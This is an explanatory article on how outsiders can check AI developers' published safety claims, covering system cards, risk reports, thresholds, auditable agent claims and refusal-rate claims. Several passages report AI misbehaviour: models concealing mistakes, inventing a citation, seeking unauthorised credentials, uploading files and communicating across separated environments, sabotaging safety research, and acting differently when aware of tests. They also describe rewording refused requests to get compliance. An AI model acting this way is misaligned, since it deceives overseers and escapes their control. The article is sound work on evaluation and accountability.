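# Checking public AI safety claims against published evidence

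## Safety claims and the documents that carry them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety documents around each release. In these documents, a company reports the tests it ran and the protections it added, and judges, for example, that the model falls short of some level of danger or that the remaining risk is low. A safety claim is a published judgement that a model, a deployment or a safeguard is acceptably safe in some stated respect. Regulators, customers and researchers rely on these claims. Few of them could repeat the tests, but they can read the document and check whether its evidence supports its conclusion. This check does not settle whether the model is safe, because a company can argue badly for a harmless model or argue well for one that later does damage.

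Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised this concern in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), before the current documents were written. AI companies had been adopting ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders usually could not tell whether a company was following them. They wanted companies to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. They pointed out that air passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions around an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. Their ten recommendations for AI included outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, and public funding for computing power so that academics could test industry's claims. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not make developers responsible.

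The most visible growth since then has been in safety documents. Twelve leading companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026).

### What a developer publishes

The safety framework comes first, often well before the model. In it, a company states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if the results are bad. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. In each area, OpenAI has set thresholds, which are capability levels at which it commits to act differently. According to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), a model that reaches the High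 threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework.

To find out where a model stands, a company runs evaluations: tests of what the model can do, or of how it tends to behave. A model may do badly on one because the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too few attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting the model's full ability to show. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts the intention to test without underestimating the model among the features that companies' frameworks share. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and its name recurs throughout this subject.)

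A company may have more than one framework. OpenAI has a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for duties under laws such as the EU AI Act. That document says the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone reading a claim about a threshold therefore needs to know which company, framework and version the threshold comes from.

A system card is written by the developer's own staff, published with the model, and sets out the grounds for one release decision. It developed from the model card, a structured description of a trained model that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. In *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the AI Research Center (writing as tairc) says that a model card describes a model, while a system card describes the assembled product, including any filters, tools and monitoring around the model. Companies do not keep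 to this usage. Some cover the model, the product and the full test results in one publication under either name, so a reader has to work out whether a given result applies to the model or the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) illustrates the current scale, with chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, each of the three risk areas, and safeguards. It also includes separate sets of biological tests for the High and Critical thresholds, and a change log.

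A risk report covers more than one release. In it, the developer argues for an overall level of risk from the models it has, including those that only its own staff use, so the report bears on whether the company can continue as it is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the trial version of this new form. It concluded that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is much more elaborate. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One is that the company's own list of threats is sufficient. The report also records changes to Anthropic's policy since the previous edition, including new thresholds for automated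 AI research and for novel weapons.

Outside reviewers write the remaining kind of document, mainly for people who cannot see what the reviewers saw. They can agree with a developer's conclusion while disputing the argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same section of the August edition, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

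The value of such a statement depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Giving reviewers more access does not guarantee that readers will see more of the evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment with this deeper access, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

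### Descriptive and normative statements

"The model scores 60% on this test" is a descriptive statement, and someone with the same model and test could check it. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative, because it judges the result against a standard of what is acceptable. No score establishes that conclusion without a further premise, for example that a model scoring below 70% could not help anyone do serious harm. That premise can be false even when the score is accurate.

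The wording of a claim does not always settle whether it is descriptive or normative. Vishwarupe and colleagues, whose paper asks a leading machine-learning conference to set disclosure rules, classify claims by how they are used. They call a claim normative if its authors use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue for a deployment decision, a threshold crossing or the adequacy of a protection. In one of their examples, a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public collection of such prompts. The figure alone is descriptive, but it becomes part of a safety claim once a company offers it as a reason to release the model.

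Samadi uses a wider definition that includes unstated claims, such as a table or scorecard from which readers may infer that a risk is under control. This definition is probably more useful for reading system cards, because good results listed under the name of a danger can reassure readers even when the company has made no statement they could hold it to.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of statement tend to come with different amounts of evidence. In a paper that argues for a reform, Vishwarupe and colleagues grade the reproducibility of ordinary image-recognition results as high and that of a model card's overall conclusion as near zero. The grades are their own, but the gap between them is believable, since anyone can download a standard benchmark, while a conclusion about overall risk draws on much that only the company knows.

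### Kinds of safety claim

Samadi distinguishes nine kinds of claim. Arguments for release rely mostly on five of them, and a single paragraph of a system card may contain several.

A capability claim is about what a model can or cannot do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that it saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities in cybersecurity. Claims of inability are harder to support than claims of ability, because one success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. This is why elicitation gets so much attention.

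In a threshold claim, a company says whether a model meets one of the company's own thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and finds that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. A finding that a model falls below a threshold deserves more scrutiny, because it excuses the company from the extra duties that come with treating a model as dangerous. A reader loses little by accepting the opposite finding. Four months later, OpenAI determined that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did meet the High threshold for self-improvement, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

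Safeguard claims concern the controls meant to prevent a model's capabilities from causing harm: training the model to refuse, software that screens requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it had adapted its safeguards to each model "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". "Sufficiently" is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and a reader can't tell from the number of safeguards how much risk OpenAI was prepared to leave.

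Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and claims about it are the broadest of all. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasoning. That report came out before the model, so the reader has to establish whether its argument already covered Opus 5.5 or whether Anthropic has since extended it to the newer model and, if so, on what grounds.

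Governance claims are about people and procedures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI stated that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It added that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which is weaker than a commitment that they will. Outsiders can read the procedure but can't observe how OpenAI applies it. A decision to withhold a model is some evidence that the procedure is enforced. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. She did not specify the bar in that statement.

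### One case, from threat to release

These claims depend on one another in an argument for release, as a November 2026 biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reproduces the main passages of Anthropic's card.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The concern behind CB-2 is that a model could replace the scarce human experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

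Nobody can responsibly test this by having people build a weapon, so participants worked with the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then scored their reports. The scenarios are presumably harmless stand-ins. The first thing the reader has to take on trust is that skill at the stand-in tracks skill at the dangerous task.

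Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours on their own. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes the model as poor at judging what is new and which technical details matter. Readers have to rely on the graders' opinions of how long the work would take, because nobody reproduced it without the model. The scores may also understate what the model could do in a smoother set-up, because teams reported serious operational problems that came at least partly from the product and its tools rather than from the model.

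Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. thezvi agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic needs to make clear what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. The objection is fair. A feasibility score of 4 might have been enough, or 30 working days saved, or neither. Unless Anthropic says in advance, even a reader who follows the results closely can't tell whether the conclusion came from them or from a general impression that the model was only a little better than the last.

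**Safeguards and release.** Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names: Mythos 5.2, with more permissive safeguards, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity, and Fable 5.2, with stricter ones. Anthropic's policy ties stronger capabilities to stronger safeguards, so if the company wrongly found that the model was below a capability threshold, it would have applied safeguards meant for a less dangerous model. Even if the threshold finding is right, readers depend on Anthropic's word that the safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and that whoever approved the release weighed the mixed results above as well as the finding itself.

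## What makes a claim checkable by an outsider

In the Mythos 5.2 assessment, Anthropic published its results without saying which results would have changed its conclusion. Naming them in advance is one of several things a developer has to do before outsiders can check a claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out a full list for claims about agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending emails. On this definition, a claim is auditable when its author has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

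- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which states what the records would have to show for the claim to stand or fall

"Our agent is safe" doesn't specify a rule for judging the claim, the records to apply it to, or when the rule was chosen. The timing matters because someone who picks the rule after seeing the records can usually find one that the records satisfy. Zhao adapted the definition of a checkable claim from professional assurance work. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, before taking on a job, practitioners ask whether they have suitable criteria and can obtain the evidence they need.

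### Three verdicts

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to an auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a named policy. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. Three records bear on the claim, each kept by a different system. The agent keeps its own log, a separate server logs the permissions it issues, and a mail gateway logs every external email that passes through it.

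The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one of these emails broke the policy. It is supported if the records demonstrably include every such email and all of them complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. In the example, the agent sent one email to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no permission for that email, so the claim is contradicted. The firm had lost the server's log for the hour when another email was sent. That email may have had permission, so its verdict is undecidable and reporting a violation would be a mistake.

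An auditor can contradict the claim that every email was authorized by finding one that was not, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor must rule out an unauthorized email that nobody recorded. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sent a third without permission and left it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot justify "supported" or "contradicted" and must answer "undecidable". A digital signature on the log does not help, because it protects existing entries but cannot reveal one the agent never made. The auditor could find the third email in the gateway's log, because the agent cannot keep emails out of it.

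The proof assumes that the independent writers record accurately and that the agent's operator leaves actions out but never invents them. Contradicting a claim can also require a complete record, when the violation is that something is missing. Without the server's full log, nobody could have shown that the press email lacked a permission. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real claims.

### From agents to models

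Unlike the March emails, the requests that a model might receive cannot all be listed, so testing can contradict a claim that a model never does something but cannot support it. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) respected this limit in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* when they tested claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They reworded harmful requests that the models had refused and looked for versions that the models would answer. Where they found none, they reported "no counterexample observed" and did not call the claim verified.

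A developer can avoid this problem by claiming a rate, which a single answered request can't disprove. Readers therefore need to know which kind of claim they are reading. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests, yet Moshood and colleagues found counterexamples to six of the nine claims they could test by looking for refusals, because they read those six claims as having no exceptions.

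The scope of at least one claim is open to dispute. In a discussion of one bias benchmark, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8's tendency to decline some questions "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers got the model to list slurs against Asian Americans, and it did so again in all four repeat runs. This contradicts the claim if the claim covers everything the model writes, but not if it covers only the model's answers on the benchmark. The narrower reading seems more natural, though Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating the scope.

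The records of a model test are the requests, answers, scores and settings, and the developer usually produces all of them. An internal evaluation has no obvious independent record to check them against. The closest substitute is an outside evaluator who runs separate tests and keeps the results.

Some properties of a model leave no record in its answers. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability. But they argue that such tests cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing gives the same answers as a model that has none. This is Zhao's argument about the two histories, applied to a model's answers instead of an agent's log. Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, though they concede that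 the methods for getting it are not yet mature.

Claims are also harder to check when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that if this difference overturns a claim about deployment, the developer should limit the claim to the test conditions. If nobody can tell whether there is a difference, the developer should say what further evidence would settle the question. This is similar to Zhao's rule that anyone who reaches an undecidable verdict must name the missing record.

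### Reasoning and evidence

Checking whether a conclusion follows from the reported evidence is different from checking whether the developer reported that evidence accurately. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes an audit procedure that separates the two. The auditor first reads the company's documents and forms an initial opinion on whether they meet the criteria. The auditor then tests whether the documents are truthful, for instance by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.

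An outsider with only the public document can assess what it says but can't verify the evidence behind it. Reading alone can still be decisive. For example, a reader can see that the Mythos 5.2 assessment lacks a stated trigger, even if every number in it is correct. If a document is complete enough, a reader can also establish that its conclusion holds if the evidence is accurate. When two passages contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but a consistent document may still rest on mislabelled answers or leave out an unfavourable run. To confirm the evidence, an outsider needs raw data, access to the model or someone else's records.

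Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the conclusion. They stress that a fragile claim may be true. An undecidable claim may also be true.

Citations can make reasoning look better supported than it is. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measures of this for AI systems that write research reports, and two of them apply to any document that cites evidence. Provenance coverage measures whether a reader can trace claims to sources. Provenance soundness measures whether the sources support the claims:

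- coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims
- soundness = citations in which the source supports the claim ÷ all citations

Each citation is scored from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source supports the claim, and soundness is the share of citations that score above a chosen cut-off. In one illustration, an AI-written report makes three claims about whether looking up documents makes a model's answers more accurate. A reader can trace one of the three claims, so coverage is 0.33. One of the four citations scores above the cut-off of 0.5, so soundness is 0.25.

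A document can score well on coverage and badly on soundness. The Opus 5.5 card's reference to the August Risk Report counts towards coverage because readers can follow it, but it counts towards soundness only if the report's argument applies to the newer model. Both measures also weigh every claim or citation equally, so a system card with fifty well-cited minor claims and a badly cited main conclusion would score well. A reader should therefore start with the evidence without which the main conclusion would not follow.

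### Three depths of checking

How deeply an outsider can check a claim depends on what the developer makes available. With only the document and its sources, a reader can follow the reasoning. Rasheed and colleagues base their definition of auditability on this kind of check, saying that reviewers should be able to verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce and without repeating any experiment. That is a sensible aim for system cards because few readers could repeat the tests, but a reader who checks only the reasoning has to accept every reported number.

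If the developer also publishes the data for individual test items, readers can recompute the result. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark for methods that detect agents with more permissions than they need. A script reproduced all the scores exactly, but a reader who looked only at the overall score would have overrated one set of detection rules. The rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.601 for flagging every agent. Their scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On the source with the highest score, a rule that looked only at the order of items in a configuration scored 1.0, so success there reflected how the dataset had been built more than skill at detection.

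Rerunning the test is the deepest check, because it produces new evidence. It has practical limits:

- **Variation.** Models can answer the same request differently each time. Moshood and colleagues repeated every reworded request that their automated graders had flagged as answered, and only about 80% of the new responses counted as answers. A small difference between a rerun and the published figure therefore proves little.
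- **Version.** Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that settings which reduce random variation do not guarantee that the company still serves the same model.
- **Permission.** Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of nine companies had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.
- **Type of claim.** Of the 56 safety claims that Moshood and colleagues identified, outsiders could test only 29 by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned behaviour they could not observe or tests they could not repeat.

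Even a successful rerun leaves the reasoning to be checked.

### Transparency, reproducibility and formal audits

Transparency is the disclosure of information, whether or not it bears on a particular claim. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats it as one contribution to auditability, which the paper defines as the capacity of an AI system to be independently evaluated against standards set in advance. For reading a safety document, applying the term "auditability" to single claims, as Zhao does, is more useful than applying it to whole systems, because the same system card can contain some claims that outsiders can check and others that they can't.

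A large disclosure can still omit the information needed to check a claim. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this for agent logs. If a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it records. The paper also distinguishes auditability from auditing, which is reconstructing what happened, and from accountability, which requires someone to judge compliance and assign responsibility.

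Reproducibility means that someone who repeats a procedure gets the same result. Verma and colleagues list it among the things that improve auditability, but a claim can have either property without the other. Nobody can repeat the March emails, but an auditor can check them from the records. Anyone might be able to reproduce a benchmark score that supports no conclusion about safety.

Lam and colleagues say a formal audit requires an independent, trained auditor, public criteria, access to the system and a published outcome. They do not count an outsider's investigation without such access as a formal audit, so a reader who checks a system card is not auditing the company in this sense. Zhao likewise says that the three verdicts are not professional assurance opinions.

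### A refusal claim, element by element

"Our model reliably refuses harmful requests" is a typical safeguard claim, but an outsider cannot check it as worded. A checkable version would be "version V, as deployed, refuses at least 95% of requests of kind K on test T". Because T is a finite list, an outsider can run all of it, so the result can support the claim as well as contradict it. If an outsider finds a refusal rate of 91%, on a test large enough to rule out chance, that contradicts the claim. If the developer had left out any element of the claim, such as the version or the threshold, the same result would not have shown whether it was true.

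**Version V** identifies the model. Without it, the developer can reply that the claim was about a different version, and the outsider can't show otherwise. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one described in the safety documents. All nine used dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has changed the underlying model several times.

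**As deployed** covers everything around the model, such as filters and standing instructions. A company can change which requests get an answer by changing a filter, without changing the model or its name. If the claim does not say whether the filters were on, the developer and the outsider may have tested different products.

**Requests of kind K** specifies which requests the claim covers. Without it, the developer can say that the failures involved requests it never promised to refuse. A test can share a claim's topic without testing the claim. Moshood and colleagues matched requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, to claims in the same broad area of safety, but only 17 of the 29 claims they could test by prompting had even one relevant request.

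Naming the test identifies the exact requests the developer used. If the developer doesn't name it, an outsider has to assemble a different set of similar requests. The model might refuse 97% of the developer's requests and 91% of the outsider's, and both figures would be correct.

**At least 95%** is the decision rule. "Reliably" could mean 90% or 99.9%, so without a number the developer can call almost any result reliable.

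The improved sentence still does not say which records settle the claim or who writes them, which is one of Zhao's four elements. Someone has to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. Moshood and colleagues had human reviewers look at 135 answers that automated graders had labelled as compliant. The reviewers judged 19 compliant and 94 not compliant, and could not settle the rest. With that much disagreement, the same answers could give a refusal rate above 95% under one grader and below it under another. The developer therefore also needs to say who labelled the answers, what instructions they followed, and where outsiders can obtain the answers.

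The finished claim is much narrower than the original. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests in the study, and GPT-5.5 refused 93, so both would have passed a 95% rule. Rewording still produced genuine compliance for 11 of the 167 model-request pairs that the researchers could examine in this way. To go from "at least 95% on test T" to "reliably refuses harmful requests", a developer has to argue separately that the test represents what users will ask, including when they rephrase a refused request.

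## Why publishing more does not make a claim checkable

A system card can run to several hundred pages and still omit the details that would make a refusal claim checkable, such as the version, the test and the pass mark, which would fit on a single page. Readers have several problems with long documents, and publishing more would fix only some of them.

### A missing item among many

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes figures on how often the model seemed to notice that it was being tested, which matters because a model that notices may behave differently in ordinary use. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of its automated behaviour tests, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had influenced the model's choices or actions. *Anthropic should measure the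 effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an awkward number. But to judge the safety conclusion, a reader needs to know how the model would have behaved in those transcripts if it had not suspected a test, and cheema found little or no estimate of this in the card. Suspicion could make a model behave better, because it thinks someone is watching, or worse, because it thinks the situation is unreal. Without an estimate of this effect, the safety conclusion does not follow. Further behaviour tests can't replace that estimate if the model suspects those too.

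Missing items are hard to notice in a long document. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and thezvi, who reviews these cards regularly, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he has to skip various things at that length. A reader will probably do better by listing what the conclusion needs and searching for it than by reading from the first page.

Vishwarupe and colleagues list the typical gaps in the published evidence for five types of safety claim. When a developer reports a refusal rate, it tends to leave out the prompts, the graders' instructions and the reason for the pass mark. When it reports that outside testers found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reason for the threshold. The researchers based the list on their judgement, not on a count, but the Mythos 5.2 biological assessment fits it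 because the assessment does not state its trigger.

### Headlines more reassuring than the results

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers assessed the reporting but did not test the models. They concluded that Anthropic had reported several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

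The card reports a regression that the UK's AI safety institute found in its tests. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic's launch announcement had described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's headline came from an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, while the institute's figure concerned one kind. Simula's summary also gives only the ratio, which means little without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. But the headline would mislead someone who mainly worries about models sabotaging safety research.

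The criticism is weaker for another regression, in how the models respond to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic disclosed it in the card's executive summary, shortly after saying that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" in this broad area, so even a hurried reader could have seen it. But Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions in its own chat product. Other companies build products on the same model with their own instructions, so a reader can't assume that the fix reaches their users.

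Simula's researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem industry-wide. They also found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data, but they faulted it for no longer disclosing certain details about such leaks. A company can therefore publish more than its rivals and still present its results too favourably.

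### Private tests and changing products

Several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Simula's researchers concluded that outsiders could not reproduce them. Overstating a model's abilities would not usually make it look safer, so a high score that outsiders cannot reproduce is less worrying than a low score on a dangerous skill. But the same obstacles would stop outsiders from checking either score.

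Access to a product does not make a claim about it checkable if the product changes what the tester sees. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards that flag certain requests to Fable 5 affected outside evaluations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the older Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and the switch appeared only in a separate log entry. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have attributed its answers to Fable 5. Evaluators who connected to the model directly got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry with Opus 4.8. Some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the product with its refusals and substitutions. Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so these evaluators could not test it.

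Simula's researchers also objected to a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outside tester who triggered it would have recorded weaker performance and might not have known why. Anthropic later revised the card to describe what was very likely the same safeguard, which applies to the development of frontier AI models and routes requests to an Opus model. According to the change log, it no longer differs in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards, so testers should at least be able to find out when it has been triggered.

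Missing test settings are common across the industry. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, built from leaderboards, test software and contributions from 30 organisations. For each result, the database shows whether the evaluator disclosed a minimal set of details needed to rerun the test. For every model, these are the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary at random, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents also require details such as the evaluation plan.

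At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. When the settings are also missing, a reader can't tell whether different settings explain the gap.

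These figures probably make disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. The database relies partly on automatic collection, so an empty field can mean that the collection missed a detail the evaluator had published. The 5% rule also ignores chance variation. And developers are seldom the only source of results on public safety benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found results from the developer alone in 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. But outsiders often cannot run a company's private test for a weapons threshold, because they have no version of it.

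The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the group behind the database, advises readers to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact" and not to read a missing value as a low score. Developers could fill in many of these details at little risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents to make the test reproducible.

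### Selection, expertise and self-grading

A developer also decides which events readers hear about. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Models had concealed mistakes, invented a citation, sought credentials they were not authorised to have, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI called its new system for reporting such incidents voluntary, as there was no industry-wide standard for disclosing them.

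Before September, someone reading OpenAI's published documents could not have known about these incidents, and readers still can't confirm that there were only six. As with Zhao's agent logs, nobody can find an omission by reading only the account of the party that left something out. Paris, Moon and Guo argue in *Don't Trust the Process* (2026) that competition may tempt AI companies to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that limited outside access makes this easier. Companies commonly justify these limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. The incentive to mislead is a reason to want records that the companies don't control, though it doesn't show that any particular company has misled anyone.

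Even complete evidence would be hard for most readers to interpret. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. A careful reader can often answer the first two questions from the document, but the third may take a specialist. In the Mythos 5.2 assessment, for example, judging whether help with bacteriophages is a good guide to help with a weapon requires knowledge of both. Publishing thousands more transcripts would not give readers that knowledge, though it might help an expert who could then explain the result to them.

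The developer sets the threshold, designs the test, judges the result and profits from the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams may come under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. The conflict doesn't make the verdict wrong, but it gives readers reason to wonder whether a close judgement favoured the company, and they often can't tell from the document alone.

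Criticism that a company invites isn't necessarily independent. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't replace one by an outsider, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment concerns the risks from Claude models.

### How many claims readers can check

Two studies at ICML, a machine-learning conference, counted how often public claims come with enough support. The larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford.

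| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The middle column is what remains after subtracting the two published figures. Safety claims did worst of any kind of claim in the study, which gives some support to Vishwarupe and colleagues' view that the most consequential claims tend to be the least reproducible.

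Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. This range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for rating mistakes or the possibility that these documents differ from the largest companies' system cards. They may well differ, because Hugging Face hosts models from developers of every size and HELM's reports come from evaluators outside the companies.

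In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury applied a stricter test, asking whether a reader could validate a claim using only the information released alongside it. He examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found only 21% (about 13) directly verifiable. He presents the study as a proof of concept, and the percentage is rough because the sample is small. Moshood and colleagues could test about half of the claims they examined, but only by sending prompts to the models. Neither ICML study estimates how many claims are false.

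The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. It is less informative about whether their claims can be checked than it might seem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 points in 2024 to 40. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 41. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still covering this edition in October 2026.

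The scores behind the 18-point fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers added indicators, raised the standard for several others and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. Some established companies' scores also fell sharply. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's went from 60 to 31, though the changed criteria affect that comparison too. The brief attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritise transparency.

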